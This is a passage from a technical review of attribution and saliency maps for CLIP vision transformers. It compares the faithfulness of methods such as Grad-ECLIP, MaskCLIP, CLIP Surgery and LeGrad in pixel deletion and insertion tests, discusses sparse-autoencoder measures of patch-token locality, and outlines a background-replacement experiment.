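*From What to How* (2025) gives some idea of how much direct effects leave out, but it studies learned components of CLIP's activations, not patches. It ranks the components by their importance for the image-text score, then deletes or inserts them in that order. One ranking uses each component's activation multiplied by its direct match with the text. This ranking does about as well as gradient methods in the deletion test, but often does worse in the insertion test.

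### Maps from a modified network

Self-self attention gives each patch an output that CLIP never uses to compute its score. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery for this reason in *Grad-ECLIP*. Both methods build their maps from the forward pass alone, so the maps may highlight features that CLIP's score doesn't use.

The objection is weakest for MaskCLIP. Its map is computed from last-layer values that also feed into the class token, but it leaves out how much weight the class token gives to each patch. The objection is stronger for CLIP Surgery's parallel path and strongest for ProxyCLIP, whose attention weights come from DINO.

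Grad-ECLIP, the method of Zhao and colleagues, starts from the gradient of the score. Let $v_{ic}$ be channel $c$ of patch $i$'s value in the last layer, and $o_{0c}$ the same channel of the class token's attention result. The map is

$$H_i=\max\!\Big(0,\;\lambda_i\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}\Big),\qquad w_c=\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{sim}(I,t)}{\partial o_{0c}}$$

The gradient $w_c$ measures how strongly each channel affects the score for this text. If $\lambda_i$ were the class token's attention weight, the expression would be close to the patch's last-layer contribution. Zhao and colleagues found the resulting maps too sparse, so they instead take the product of the class token's query with each patch's key and rescale these products to run from 0 to 1.

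Grad-ECLIP also computes the map with one attention head in place of the original 12. With all 12 heads, the map highlights the object and some of its surroundings. The paper prefers the cleaner single-head map, but if the original heads use the surroundings, that map leaves out part of what CLIP relies on. Grad-ECLIP therefore also describes a slightly modified network. The map may still highlight the right pixels, which can be tested.

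### Deleting and inserting pixels

A deletion test removes pixels in the order a map ranks them and measures how quickly CLIP's accuracy falls. An insertion test adds them back in the same order and measures how quickly accuracy rises. Zhao and colleagues ran both tests on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ViT-B/16, changing 0.5% of the pixels at each of 100 steps. The score is the average accuracy over the steps, so a lower score is better for deletion and a higher score is better for insertion.

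They also compared the maps with human-drawn outlines for 12,419 ImageNet-S images. In the table, GAME weights attention by gradients, Rollout multiplies the attention maps of successive layers, and M2IB searches for compressed features that preserve the match with the text. All values are percentages. For the deletion and insertion tests, methods that take a text were given the correct class name.

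| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Top pixel on object | Average precision | Mask IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 24.6 | 38.4 | 89.0 | 56.6 | 28.7 |
| MaskCLIP | 28.5 | 33.4 | 40.4 | 45.6 | 24.8 |
| CLIP Surgery | 31.2 | 38.3 | 57.6 | 46.1 | 34.7 |
| GAME | 33.6 | 36.1 | 47.1 | 40.7 | 8.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.2 | 26.8 | 18.5 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| M2IB | 36.3 | 33.5 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 14.7 |
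| Raw attention | 38.3 | 24.9 | 12.2 | 28.8 | 0.1 |
| Rollout | 40.8 | 28.0 | 13.8 | 33.5 | 1.1 |

The ranking by deletion doesn't match the ranking by mask IoU. CLIP Surgery has the best masks but comes third in the deletion test, behind MaskCLIP, whose masks are ten points worse. The two measures also conflict in Zhao and colleagues' ablation, where removing the spatial weight $\lambda_i$ raises mask IoU from 28.7 to 33.1 but worsens the deletion score from 24.6 to 25.4.

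Still, the two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.81 over the eight methods, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation rises to 0.95 when average precision replaces mask IoU. Like deletion, average precision depends only on the order of the pixels.

Zhao and colleagues attribute CLIP Surgery's result to its flat maps, which have nearly the same high value all over the object. Suppose a dog covers 40 patches and CLIP's score depends mainly on five patches on its head. With a flat map, the deletion test removes the 40 patches in arbitrary order, so it has to remove about half of them to remove half of the important ones. With a map that peaks on the head, it removes those five first. Even a perfect human outline would do poorly here, because it doesn't rank the patches within the object. In the insertion test, where locating the object matters more, CLIP Surgery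 and Grad-ECLIP are practically tied.

CLIP Surgery does worse with full sentences. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues deleted pixels from COCO images in the order each method ranked them and measured how often CLIP's first choice of caption was still correct. A lower score means the method better identified the pixels that mattered. The average was 15.2% with MaskCLIP's ranking, 15.5% with Grad-ECLIP's and 23.8% with CLIP Surgery's. Raw attention, which ignores the caption, also did better than CLIP Surgery, at 19.2%.

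### The same kind of test for patch contributions

Zhao and colleagues didn't test the patch contributions or GEM. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) tested the contributions but left MaskCLIP, CLIP Surgery and GEM out of its main comparison. Its method measures how the score would change with each attention weight, keeps the positive gradients and averages them over heads, tokens and layers. For each intermediate layer, the score comes from the average of that layer's tokens, which is another quantity that CLIP itself never computes.

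They erased between 0% and 90% of each image, once starting with the most relevant pixels and once with the least relevant. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, using maps for the correct class, and the maps' agreement with human annotations.

| Map | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Average precision, ImageNet-Segmentation | mIoU, ImageNet-Segmentation | IoU over points, OpenImages-V7 |
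|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 20.23 | 46.97 | 76.05 | 43.83 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.86 | 45.26 | 70.30 | 44.50 | 8.72 |
| Patch contributions | 14.26 | 52.81 | 81.40 | 40.26 | 9.44 |
| LeGrad | 13.97 | 52.27 | 82.49 | 58.66 | 48.38 |

Patch contributions and LeGrad score almost the same in both erasure tests, but LeGrad scores five times as high on OpenImages. The threshold probably explains most of this difference. Bousselham and colleagues rescale every map from 0 to 1 and count everything above 0.5 as object. If a few patches contribute much more than the rest, most of the object falls below 0.5.

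The ImageNet results support this explanation. Gandelsman and colleagues reported an mIoU of 54.50 for the contributions on the same dataset, 14 points higher, but almost the same average precision (81.61). The pixel rankings in the two evaluations were evidently similar, but the masks made from them were very different.

Both papers test GAME, so it can serve as a baseline for a rough comparison between the two families of method. MaskCLIP's deletion score is 15% lower than GAME's, CLIP Surgery's is 7% lower and Grad-ECLIP's is 27% lower. In the LeGrad paper, the score for patch contributions is 19% lower than GAME's. The two papers erase different shares of the image and may use different CLIP weights, so these figures suggest only that contributions are about as faithful as MaskCLIP and perhaps more faithful than CLIP Surgery.

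### What the tests can't settle

Later methods do much better in these tests. *Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a deletion score 17.2% lower than Grad-ECLIP's and an insertion score 21.5% higher. *Less is More* (2025), which treats the model as a black box and selects small sets of image regions, reports improvements of 32.6% and 61.8% with ViT-L. So Grad-ECLIP's good results don't mean its maps show everything CLIP relies on.

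An image with holes in it also differs from anything CLIP saw in training, so accuracy may fall because of the holes as well as the missing evidence. What fills the holes can change the result too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that, with models for breast MRI scans, the order of the two best methods in the deletion test depended on the replacement. Its preferred solution is to block attention to the removed patches, so that nothing has to replace them. The same reversal may not happen with CLIP, but small differences in the tables above may depend on the choice of replacement.

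Zhao and colleagues also tested whether maps help people predict CLIP's behaviour. They showed 34 participants an image with two captions and asked which one CLIP would score higher. Participants were right 67.6% of the time without maps and 80.0% of the time with Grad-ECLIP's maps. But every participant answered without maps first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The reported p-value of 0.032 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.066.

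Even a faithful map shows only where the evidence is. Zhao and colleagues infer from a few example pictures that CLIP recognises bananas more by their yellow colour than by their curved shape. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a map can't separate them unless the image is also changed, for example by recolouring the banana.

### Local and global features in the patch tokens

Measuring token locality requires a different kind of experiment. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (April 2026) published a way to measure how much the content of CLIP's final patch tokens depends on context. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each token as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For ViT-B/16, the dictionary has 24,576 features, and about 30 are active in a typical token.

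They then cut two overlapping crops from every image, shifted by one patch horizontally and vertically. The patches in the overlap have identical pixels in both crops, but a different position in the grid and slightly different surroundings. If a feature depends only on a patch's own content, it should appear on the same patches both times. For feature $j$, the contextual dependency score measures how far its activation moves:

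$$\mathrm{CDS}_j=\frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\!\left(M_{j,1}^{(m)},M_{j,2}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $M_{j,1}^{(m)}$ and $M_{j,2}^{(m)}$ are the feature's normalised activation maps on the overlap, for the five images that activate it most. EMD is the earth mover's distance, the average distance the activation has to move to turn one map into the other, and $D$ is the diagonal of the overlap. Ro and colleagues call features with low scores local and those with high scores global. They chose the threshold for each model from the distribution of scores.

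In ViT-B/16, 17,329 features are local and 7,247 are global. Global features make up about 5% of the total activation in normal tokens and 89% in outlier tokens. When the crop shifts by one patch, the last layer's attention to outliers moves an average of 5.4 patches relative to the picture, compared with 2.5 for attention to other tokens. A patch therefore becomes an outlier largely because of its surroundings and position rather than its own pixels.

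To find out what each of the two groups is useful for, Ro and colleagues subtracted one group at a time from the patch tokens and trained linear models on the remainder. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, using the averaged patch tokens, and mIoU on ADE20K.

| Encoder | Task | All features | Global removed | Local removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 74.82 | 75.54 | 64.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | ADE20K | 25.87 | 26.02 | 11.65 |
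| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 80.82 | 81.28 | 78.30 |
| ViT-L/14 | ADE20K | 26.66 | 26.44 | 13.89 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | ImageNet | 80.69 | 82.11 | 82.89 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | ADE20K | 24.89 | 24.00 | 15.48 |

Segmentation depends mainly on the local features. Removing them lowers the score by 9 to 14 points, while removing the global ones lowers it by less than one. In classification, ViT-L/14 loses only 2.5 points without its local features, and the version for larger images improves. The final patch tokens thus contain a good deal of information about the image as a whole. However, some local information may have survived the subtraction, because the remainder includes the part of the tokens that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, about 10 to 18% of their variance.

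A feature that counts as "local" in these results may still draw on other patches. With ViT-B/16, the overlap covers 169 of the 196 patches in each crop, so a bird on a lake in one crop is on the same lake in the other. A feature on the bird that depends on the water would stay in place and count as local. The study also measures the tokens that come out of the last block, whereas the contributions come from tokens that enter the last few blocks.

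### Keeping the bird and changing the background

The direct test is to leave the bird's pixels unchanged, replace the background and measure how much the bird's contributions change. Let $o$ be the bird, $b$ and $b'$ two backgrounds, $O$ the set of patches that lie entirely on the bird, $s_i$ the contribution of patch $i$ to "waterbird" minus "landbird", and $S$ the total difference between the two scores. The share of the change that appears on the bird is

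$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\sum_{i\in O}\left[s_i(o,b)-s_i(o,b')\right]}{S(o,b)-S(o,b')}$$

Suppose the bird's patches add 0.03 on a lake and the background adds 0.04. On grass, the same bird's patches add −0.01 and the background adds −0.03. The total falls by 0.11, and 0.04 of this drop appears on the bird although none of its pixels changed. The leakage is 36%, which is the share of the background's effect that a contribution map would place on the bird.

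Some leakage would occur even with perfectly local tokens, because a more prominent background draws attention away from the bird. For one head, with weight $\alpha_i$ and text score $u_i$ on the first background and $\alpha_i'$ and $u_i'$ on the second, the change in a patch's contribution splits into two parts:

$$\alpha_i u_i-\alpha_i'u_i'=(\alpha_i-\alpha_i')\,u_i+\alpha_i'\,(u_i-u_i')$$

The first part comes from the attention weights and the second from the token's content. Only the second measures a lack of token locality.

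The experiment would need a control that replaces one lake with another, since pasting a bird into any new picture may slightly change the bird's tokens. The reverse experiment, with a new bird on the same lake, would show whether background patches carry information about the object, as Shi and colleagues' account of lazy aggregation predicts.

Neither Gandelsman and colleagues nor Ro and colleagues report this measurement. The Waterbirds experiment compares the accuracy of whole groups of pictures and doesn't track contributions from individual patches. The shifted crops keep pixels fixed and track individual features, but they leave nearly all the background in place.
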